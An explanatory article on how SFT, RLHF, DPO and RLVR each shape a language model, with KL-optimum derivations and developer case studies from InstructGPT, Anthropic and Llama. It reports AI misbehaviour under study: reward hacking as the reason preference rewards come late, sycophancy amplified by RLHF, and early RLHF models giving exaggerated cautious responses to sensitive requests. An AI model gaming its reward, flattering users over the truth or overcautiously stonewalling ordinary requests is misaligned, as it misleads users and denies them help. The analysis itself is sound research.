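# How much of a language model's final behaviour is set by late-stage preference data

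## The stages of training and the claim about late preference data

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained in stages, each with its own data and objective. One of the later stages uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. Many people believe that the preference data a developer gathers shortly before release largely determines how the finished model behaves. This belief combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

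### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. The base model already had the fact, and post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, changed how the model used it.

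OpenAI set the template for post-training with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it from the base model GPT-3 in three steps.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction; only the text has changed.
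2. **Reward modelling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO raised the probability of the higher-scoring ones. A KL penalty, whose strength is the number beta, discouraged the model from drifting away from the SFT version, which served as the reference model.

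If the reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The raw judgements are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

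Training a model towards preferred answers is called preference optimisation. When it uses a reward model, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second and third steps can repeat, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers, and each cycle is called a round.

Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time. This large effect combines the contributions of SFT and preference optimisation. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so prompting alone could achieve part of the gain.

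Developers have since added two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. RLVR often uses GRPO, a variant of PPO.

In *Preference Data*, Lambert constructs an example pair from a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and does not follow it. The record contains only the request, the two poems and a mark showing that the first was preferred. The preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other. The record also doesn't include the reason for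 the choice, and in this example there are two possible reasons, because Lambert also thinks the rejected poem is worse as a poem. A model trained on many such pairs may learn the rule, the better verse, or some feature nobody had in mind.

### Where preference training sits in 2026

Pipelines have grown much larger since InstructGPT. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from repeated rounds of preference training in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, to open recipes in 2024 that ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and then to reasoning models in 2025 centred on large-scale RLVR.

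*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published at Amazon, describes a full training pipeline with eight stages. The first is SFT, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions. The model then practises with tools in three stages, as a general agent, a coding agent and a search agent. The last stage is RLHF, the preference training that was once the main part of the process. The SFT stage uses about nine million examples, and Chang and colleagues regard it as the place where the model acquires broad abilities rather than as a warm-up.

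Chang and colleagues left the preference reward until the end to limit the model's exposure to it, because they were concerned about reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. A judge's opinion of an open-ended answer is easier to game than a test or a check for a correct number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar choice, using preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage because longer training on that signal may lead to reward hacking. Since both recipes put preference training late partly to limit how much of it the model received, its late position is poor evidence that it has a large influence.

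The position of preference tuning also varies. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that, like Amazon's, leaves chat and style to the last reinforcement learning stage. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a short DPO run comes early, followed by three reinforcement learning runs and two short SFT stages. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes one stage that combines signals from reward models, automatic checks and task success, so there is no separate preference stage. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work.

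Some developers also use distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, in that order, with distillation across the stages so that the model does not forget earlier skills. Lambert and Timbers describe a newer pattern in DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers train more than ten specialist models and then distil them into a single student. Preference data used to train a teacher can then influence the finished model indirectly.

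### What "late" and "decides" could mean

"Late preference data" can refer to the data a developer collected last, the data the model trained on last, or the last kind of training the model went through, and people tend not to distinguish between these.

Preference data can easily be late in one sense but not in another. Anthropic's researchers, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), collected comparisons on their best current model, mixed them with all their earlier ones, and trained a new model on the pool instead of continuing with the old one, so the newest comparisons were only part of the mixture. Meta likewise kept its initial 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs in the data throughout Llama 2's RLHF, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. In Rufus-Air, RLHF is the last kind of training,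 but Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation for any stage. In Limite 1B, the final updates come from reinforcement learning, long after training on the preference pairs has ended.

Two forum users also raised opposing concerns about the order of training stages, though neither offered measurements. One, posting as Cam, observed that the developers of three open models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, had probably run RLVR before preference training. Cam worried that a model might form its goals during the long early stage, and that later alignment training would then have less effect. The other replied that spreading RLHF evenly through the process is also risky, because the last updates, which might have the most influence, could then come mostly from verifiable tasks.

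The strong version of the claim is that late preference data decides most of a model's behaviour, including its values and safety, while the weak version is that it decides style and tone. Lambert comes close to the weak version, describing preference fine-tuning as "largely about style of language and subtle human preferences", with a smaller gain in capability. *What Broke & Why* concludes that it "shapes taste well and correctness poorly".

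Lambert does object to the word "just" in "just style", because style is a large part of how information gets across to a reader. He also rejects the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. He counters that reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to reason at length and score higher across a range of tests. This is a good argument that post-training matters, but it gives little support for the importance of late preference data, because the training he describes uses verifiable rewards.

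Some of the strong version's appeal may come from how developers talk. The RLHF Book's earlier chapter *Product, UX, and Model Character* calls RLHF "the final training stage before release" and adds that post-training is the quickest place to add a new feature. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Thomas Scialom, who led alignment on Llama 3, said he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preferences. But a model could owe most of its behaviour to something earlier even if RLHF comes last and preference data is the best use of additional money.

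### Three ways to measure a stage's contribution

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind left preference training out of two Gemini models, applying only SFT to the pretrained versions and comparing the results with the production models. Contrary to the team's initial expectations, the SFT-only and production versions were very similar on most safety-relevant measures. The team warns against extending this finding to other model families. The comparison also leaves out every stage after SFT at once, so it cannot rule out that preference training changed some behaviour and another stage reversed the change.

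Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after a stage is a form of the same test that takes less compute. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage raised its win rate on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on the hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. Over the same stage, two web-search scores changed by at most 0.1 points, and a third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. For this model and these tests, the results are roughly what the weak version of the claim predicts.

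The alternative is to keep the stage and swap its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models on these sets using five sequences: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The models' direct answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the training data. Sequences ending in DPO amplified the imbalance more than those ending in GRPO. Swapping the data in this way shows how far it can push a behaviour, which may be much further than a developer's ordinary data pushes it.

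The third method is to train a model against its earlier training. Liu and colleagues made eleven SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, some of which nearly always sided with Democrats' majority answers and some of which never did, and then tried to bring each back to neutral. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of answers from the two sides restored balance from every starting point. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they started, and undoing an extreme leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. From some starting points, training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture.

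DPO can therefore have a large or small effect. It moved a neutral model a long way but barely moved a committed one when the data was balanced. These results cover only multiple-choice opinions in a fairly small model, but they are enough to refute the general rule that the last stage of training determines a model's final behaviour.

### Why the contributions need not add up to 100%

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a behaviour comes from each stage. Often there is no such number. Here is an invented example, in which each figure is the share of answers that flatter the user:

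| | Without preference optimisation | With preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without SFT** | 10% (base model) | 40% |
| **With SFT** | 30% | 45% |

Removing preference optimisation from the full pipeline lowers flattery from 45% to 30%, so by this measure the late stage adds 15 points. Applying it directly to the base model raises flattery from 10% to 40%, an increase of 30 points. Both measurements are correct. Similarly, SFT adds 20 points when applied alone to the base model, but removing it from the full pipeline lowers flattery by only 5. The full pipeline raises flattery by 35 points, while the two stages' separate effects on the base model sum to 50 and their leave-one-out effects sum to 20. The sums differ because the stages overlap, with SFT already producing some of the flattery that preference optimisation would otherwise add.

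Averaging over the two possible orders gives 22.5 points for preference optimisation and 12.5 for SFT, which sum to 35, but this is a convention for splitting the overlap and doesn't describe anything that happened in training.

In practice the top right cell is often missing. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT because their base models first had to learn to reply with an option number, which the later methods required. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar case with a search agent. Before SFT, every attempt failed the format check, so the reward stayed flat and reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce. SFT on a few hundred worked examples fixed this. In these cases the stages complement each other, and the late stage alone would have added almost nothing.

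The split can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports how much each stage narrowed the range of continuations that the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 models were likely to produce when writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut that range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

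## What the training objectives predict about a late stage

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to every answer. According to this solution, a late preference stage should change a behaviour anywhere from hardly at all to almost completely, depending on the strength of the KL penalty, the reward gap and the model's starting point. The stage's position in the training order makes no difference in this ideal case. Order starts to matter when real training falls short of the ideal, and either the earlier or the later stage can then have more influence.

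### The optimum of reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward model's score. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. RLHF maximises the average reward minus beta times this divergence:

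J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The solution takes three steps.

1. Combine the two sums into one: J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. The products q(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z. This gives a proper probability distribution, p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, p\*).
3. Training cannot change β log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when p = p\*.

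The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/beta), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/beta) as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. Under this interpretation, preference training always updates the reference model's existing behaviour, and beta sets the weight of the new evidence. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

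Z is awkward because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels when one compares two answers, A and B:

log(p\*(A)/p\*(B)) = log(q(A)/q(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the reward gap divided by beta. The same rule holds for two kinds of answer, such as flattering and not flattering, if all answers within each kind have the same reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same optimum. They rearranged the formula to give the reward, r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z, and put this into the rule that a labeller prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Log Z cancels again, which leaves

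P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B)))

DPO predicts the labellers' choices using only the language model and its reference model, and adjusts the language model until the predictions fit the recorded choices. With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, it reaches the same p\* as RLHF with a perfect reward model.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and flattering answers score 1 point more than the others. With beta at 1, the odds rise by a factor of e, to 0.68, and the flattery rate becomes about 40%. The table gives the flattery rate at the optimum for three values of beta and two starting rates.

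| Starting rate | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 40% | 65% | above 99.9% |
| **0.1%** | 0.3% | 0.7% | 96% |

A late stage with the same preference data can therefore leave a rare behaviour rare or make it nearly universal, depending on beta. These values of beta are realistic. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments. In this example, that range would raise a starting rate of 20% to anywhere between 23% and effectively 100%. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

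The objective can turn a moderate majority among labellers into almost uniform behaviour in the model. A reward gap of 1 point corresponds to about 73% of labellers preferring the flattering answer. If the reference model flattered half the time, the optimal flattery rate would match the labellers' 73% with beta at 1 and exceed 99.99% with beta at 0.1.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the same rule in terms of votes. The new odds of A over B are the old odds times (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/beta). If every labeller prefers A, the new odds are infinite for any beta. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every recorded vote unanimous, so beta alone does not stop DPO from continuing to raise the odds of the preferred response.

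### When preference data produces flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this analysis to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. In its theory, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds, so labellers' choices on those pairs matter more than the total size of the dataset. Strong preferences also count for more than mild ones. For example, if 60% of labellers favour agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but 99% favour correction on the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

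To see how common such gaps are, they took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers to each prompt from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one, which applies the reward without any training. Selecting from more samples with the same reward model increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and reduced it on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

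Strong optimisation can make a type of answer more common even when it scores worse on average. Suppose 99% of flattering answers score 0 and 1% score 3, while every other answer scores 0.5. Flattering answers have the lower average, and with beta at 1 the optimum cuts flattery from 20% to about 15%. Lowering beta to 0.2 strengthens the optimisation and gives the few high-scoring flattering answers so much weight that flattery rises above 99%. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general.

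They also argue that a model confident in its own knowledge is almost immune, because the change in the flattery rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate. This protection holds only under weak optimisation. In the table above, a starting rate of 0.1% protects the model when beta is 0.5, but not when beta is 0.1.

### Two stages in a row

Suppose a developer runs two preference stages, and the second uses the model produced by the first as its reference. At the exact optimum, each stage adds its reward gap divided by its beta to the log-odds. The total is the same in either order, so the later stage has no advantage. If one stage adds 2 to the log-odds of flattery and the other subtracts 2, a model that started with a 20% chance of flattery ends with a 20% chance, whichever stage came last.

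Equal changes in log-odds can look unequal as percentages. If two stages each add 2 to the log-odds of flattery, its rate rises from 20% to 65% and then to 93%. A developer comparing checkpoints would see a rise of 45 points followed by one of 28, and might conclude that the first stage had mattered more.

This sum does not apply to SFT, because its objective has no reference model. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of answers in the training data, regardless of how it behaved before. At the optimum, late SFT therefore replaces earlier behaviour on the prompts it covers, while late preference optimisation adjusts it. This would explain why an even mixture of opinions made Liu and colleagues' models neutral under SFT but barely moved them under DPO. An even mixture gives a reward gap of zero, which leaves the log-odds of a model that already favours one side unchanged.

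*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find one close to the starting model, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. In their experiments on language models and robotic models, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT did at similar performance on the new task, and forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model.

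Although log-odds add up across stages, a later stage can still worsen the model's performance on an earlier stage's objective. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove that if SFT has matched its data exactly, subsequent reinforcement learning cannot improve the fit and generally worsens it. This is close to true by definition, since a perfect match has no room to improve, but their formula also gives how much worse the fit gets. If the SFT data contains 20% flattery, the example's reward gap raises the SFT loss by about 0.10 per answer with beta at 1, 0.42 with beta at 0.5 and 6.4 with beta at 0.1. They also prove that SFT after reinforcement learning can lower the reward already achieved. Their experiments showed both effects, but only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and one dataset of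 grammar judgements. A higher SFT loss is not necessarily a fault, because any preference stage that changes the model's behaviour tends to raise it.

### Training that stops early

Developers rarely train to the optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy verifiable rewards, treats the KL penalty as pulling the log-odds back towards those of the reference model, more strongly the further apart they are. As a simplification, suppose the reward pushes the log-odds up at a constant rate equal to the reward gap. After time t, the log-odds have moved by (gap/β)(1 − exp(−βt)), which is close to gap × t early in training for any β.

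If training in the flattery example stops at t = 2, a starting rate of 20% becomes about 37% with beta at 1, 47% with beta at 0.5 and 60% with beta at 0.1. At the optimum, the rates would be 40%, 65% and above 99.9%. Stopping early makes the result depend much less on beta and much more on the length of the stage. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly observes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance.

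To measure how far some models were from the optimum, Chen and colleagues checked how often each model gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Four openly available 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 and 2024 did so for 40–54% of pairs, while the median accuracy at the ideal optimum was between 73% and 99%. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

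The log-odds explain part of the reason. With beta at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 moves the log-odds by 10. If the reference model's log-odds for the preferred answer start at −20, which can easily happen when two long answers differ in many words, perfect training raises them only to −10, and the ranking is still wrong. The ranking measurement understates how much behaviour changed, however, because a model may never produce either recorded answer. The models are also old, so the figures are better evidence that the gap can be large than of its size today.

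Training can also miss the optimum by concentrating too much on a few answers. In theory, two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, which preserves the model's variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that, with pass/fail rewards, training drifts towards a few correct answers despite the KL penalty when beta is small and the network cannot represent the exact optimum.

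### Answers too rare to sample

The formula assumes that training takes account of every possible answer, but PPO and GRPO learn only from answers the model produces, which is why the search agent mentioned earlier needed SFT first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak ability but cannot introduce one that is entirely absent. The evidence on how strict this limit is remains mixed. Niu and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning unlocked abilities that the SFT models lacked and another in which it only amplified existing behaviour.

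Reinforcement learning learns only from answers the model samples, which can give the earlier stage an advantage. Suppose an early stage penalises flattery by 1 point with beta at 0.1, reducing flattering answers from 20% to about one in 88,000. A later stage with an equal and opposite reward should restore the original 20%. But if it samples 31,000 answers, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, it has only about a 30% chance of producing a flattering one. The late preference data could strongly favour flattery and still have almost no effect. DPO avoids this obstacle because its pairs can contain answers from other models or people.

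*SRFT* (2025) reports a related order effect for reasoning. SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave large gains, while the reverse order gave worse results on every benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the models' answers were almost deterministic, and the models seemed to have little capacity left to learn from SFT. This conflicts with the idealised picture in which late SFT simply replaces the effects of earlier training.

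### Which model serves as the reference

The contributions add up only if each stage takes the previous stage's model as its reference. If the developer instead keeps the original SFT model as the reference for both stages, the log-odds at the second stage's optimum are the SFT model's log-odds plus the second reward gap divided by beta. The first stage has no effect on that optimum, even though the second stage started from its weights. If training reaches the optimum, the last preference data therefore decides everything that preference training contributes.

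If the reference is reset after every round, the penalty limits only the movement within each round. With beta at 1 and a constant gap of 1, flattery rises from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four rounds. Ten such rounds have the same effect as a single round with beta at 0.1, so a developer could use a cautious setting each time and still end up with an extreme model.

Neither effect arises if the developer restarts training on pooled comparisons, as Anthropic did in 2022, because training then involves only one reward gap and one reference model.

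### Prompts outside the late data

The objective defines its optimum separately for each prompt. It specifies no change for prompts unlike any in the late data, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts alters its answers to others. The KL penalty offers limited protection against this, because developers compute it on the prompts in the preference stage.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that a late preference stage unintentionally changed how a model identified itself. When asked who it was, the model called itself "ChatGLM" after SFT but "an AI assistant" after RLHF. The developers attributed the change to the different data in the two stages, and added a supervised loss to the reward and KL penalty to counter it.

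Forgetting can also come from SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) finds that in reasoning training, reinforcement learning after SFT mainly restores abilities that SFT had damaged, and that it cannot restore them if SFT ran too long.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The theorem does not show that such datasets are typical. In experiments on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the final model favoured the SFT objective even when DPO had five times as much training. This is good evidence that the last stage has an advantage, but the last stage here was SFT, which had no penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

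Their remedy is to alternate between the two objectives during a single run, and they prove that the distance from the best compromise then shrinks towards zero as training continues. In tests on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with answers from the preference dataset. Models trained on one objective after the other won 57–66% of comparisons, while models trained by random alternation won 86–88%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by less than 3 points, so in this experiment the order of training affected win rates much more than general knowledge.

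## What developers report about collecting preference data in rounds

The calculations above treat the reward as fixed. In practice, a reward model becomes less reliable as the chat model's answers move away from the kinds that labellers originally compared. Developers therefore train in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. In their published accounts, they agree that fresh comparisons help, but they mostly add them to the old ones, so the newest batch is rarely the only preference data that shapes the finished model.

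### Why reward models go out of date

Suppose an early chat model uses at most one emoji per answer, and labellers slightly prefer the answers that have one. The comparisons include no answers with ten emojis, so the reward model may well score such an answer higher still. Reinforcement learning then makes emoji-filled answers more common. If labellers compare the new model's answers, they can reject those with too many emojis, and the next reward model learns that more emojis are not always better.

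*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's reward models were least reliable at high scores. The researchers attributed this to a lack of comparisons between very good answers, so they regularly refreshed the data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for repeated RLHF, similarly explains that new data covers answers unlike those in the old comparisons.

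Better answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all the data, matched crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons between answers from the early models. That fell to 70% for answers that were the highest-scoring of several samples, and to 67% for answers from models that had already gone through RLHF.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's refreshed model to the earlier one, but the refreshed model was also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. So the researchers ran two new training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the early models, and the other used a mixture of about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that replacing some old comparisons with newer ones improves helpfulness,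 even when the total stays the same. It doesn't show that the newest comparisons would have been enough by themselves, since a third of the mixture came from the early models.

Fresh comparisons also can't teach a behaviour that they don't contain. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two answers. Beyond the first turn of a conversation, the data showed what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Many early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Anthropic's researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, without changing the preference judgements.

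### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the latest chat model, so they gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and became more efficient, and the last four made up 55% of the total. A developer that keeps every comparison can therefore still end up with a dataset weighted heavily towards recent ones.

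In later rounds, as the models improved, annotators more often rated two answers as nearly equal and less often rated one as significantly better. The final helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' preference on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where they were unsure or saw a negligible difference, which is barely better than guessing. A late comparison can therefore involve the kind of answer the current model writes and still provide little information about which answer is better.

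Touvron and colleagues trained five successive RLHF versions. At first they used only rejection sampling, which here meant fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. For the third version, they used only answers from the second. Reading the outputs, they noticed that the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. They report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

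A shortage of good verse in the second version's answers is a more likely cause of this loss than late preference data. The narrow dataset consisted of the model's own best answers, not human comparisons. Touvron and colleagues also started each version from the base model, so the third version did not overwrite the second's weights. Narrow training data could cause a similar loss at any stage.

Touvron and colleagues used PPO only in the last part of the process, with a very weak KL penalty. Beta was 0.005 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so at the theoretical optimum a reward gap of 1 point would multiply an answer's odds by e^200. In practice, the length of training probably limited how much the model changed. They ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

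### How Llama 3 divided old and new comparisons

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with the same sequence of steps:

1. Annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
2. The best recent chat model wrote typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one.
3. Meta ran SFT on the pretrained model, using these selected answers alongside other data.
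4. DPO followed, using only the latest batches of comparisons, because these better matched the answers the model was likely to give.

Preference data therefore affected the model in two ways. The reward model, trained on the whole pool, influenced the SFT examples, and DPO used only the newest batches. Comparing checkpoints before and after DPO would measure only the second effect, so it would understate the contribution of preference data as a whole, and even that of the newest batches, since they had also helped train the reward model.

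Each round's SFT started again from the pretrained model, so one round's DPO could influence the next only through data, such as answers written by the model it produced. Interconnects concluded from Llama 3.1 and similar recipes that reaching the best model takes multiple rounds of "training and generation". An old preference can survive several restarts if each new model learns from answers that reflect it.

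The DPO stage seems to have been fairly light. Meta used only short texts for it, and the model still handled long documents just as well, provided that SFT had taught this well. The developers suspected this was because DPO involved fewer training steps than SFT. They also corrected some style problems by editing the data directly. When early rounds produced too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, they wrote rules to remove or rebalance the examples.

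### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

Meta has since published a much more detailed account of repeated training in one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that users can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions date from March 2024 to March 2025, with a public launch in July 2024. Meta mainly wanted people to use the chatbot more, and it used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly to check that the model had not lost ability.

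Training began with SFT from Llama 3.1 70B. The data included high-scoring answers to recent conversations, examples of safe behaviour and tool use, fixes for particular faults, and Llama 3.1's own SFT data. DPO came next, on a small set of comparisons that again included older Llama 3.1 data. Nie and colleagues describe this stage as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". Most of the optimisation for engagement happened in the last stage, reinforcement learning. Its main reward came from a model trained on annotators' judgements of which answer was more engaging.

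Preference data had a minor role in one late stage and a major role in the next. As in Llama 3, it also affected SFT, because the reward model selected many of the example answers.

### How quickly the reward models aged

Between September and December 2024, Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons available at the time, and tested each on every batch. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with annotators who had compared answers within ready-made conversations. Italics mark batches that a reward model had not trained on.

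| Newest batch in training | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September** | 72.5% | *57.2%* | *55.8%* | *57.5%* |
| **October** | 71.5% | 72.1% | *55.7%* | *55.5%* |
| **November** | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | *61.9%* |
| **December** | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models' accuracy on later, unseen batches was between 55.5% and 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Once a batch joined the training data, accuracy on it rose to between 72% and 74%, while accuracy on old batches fell by at most 1 point. The pattern was similar when annotators compared answers while chatting with the model themselves, but accuracy was lower, at 50–55% on unseen batches and 61–67% on new batches after training on them.

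The extra quantity of data doesn't explain these jumps, because three more batches raised accuracy on the September comparisons by less than 2 points. Each batch seems to have contained its own patterns, though their source is less clear. The chat model's answers had changed, but users' conversations and the product had also changed, so some of the ageing might have happened even if the chat model had stayed the same.

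An old reward model does not judge new answers reliably, but Meta addressed this by adding comparisons instead of starting over. The December reward model was equally accurate on the September and December batches, so it had learned the latest preferences without losing the earlier ones.

Label noise also limits these accuracy figures, so a batch of preferences can improve a reward model without raising its score on the usual test. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% on a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair.

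### Fresh conversations and fresh judgements

Nie and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. They then compared the two models on real users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them.

Breadth here is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The model trained on recent prompts scored 1.6% higher on breadth and 10.6% higher on depth. The results have no confidence intervals, so their precision is hard to judge.

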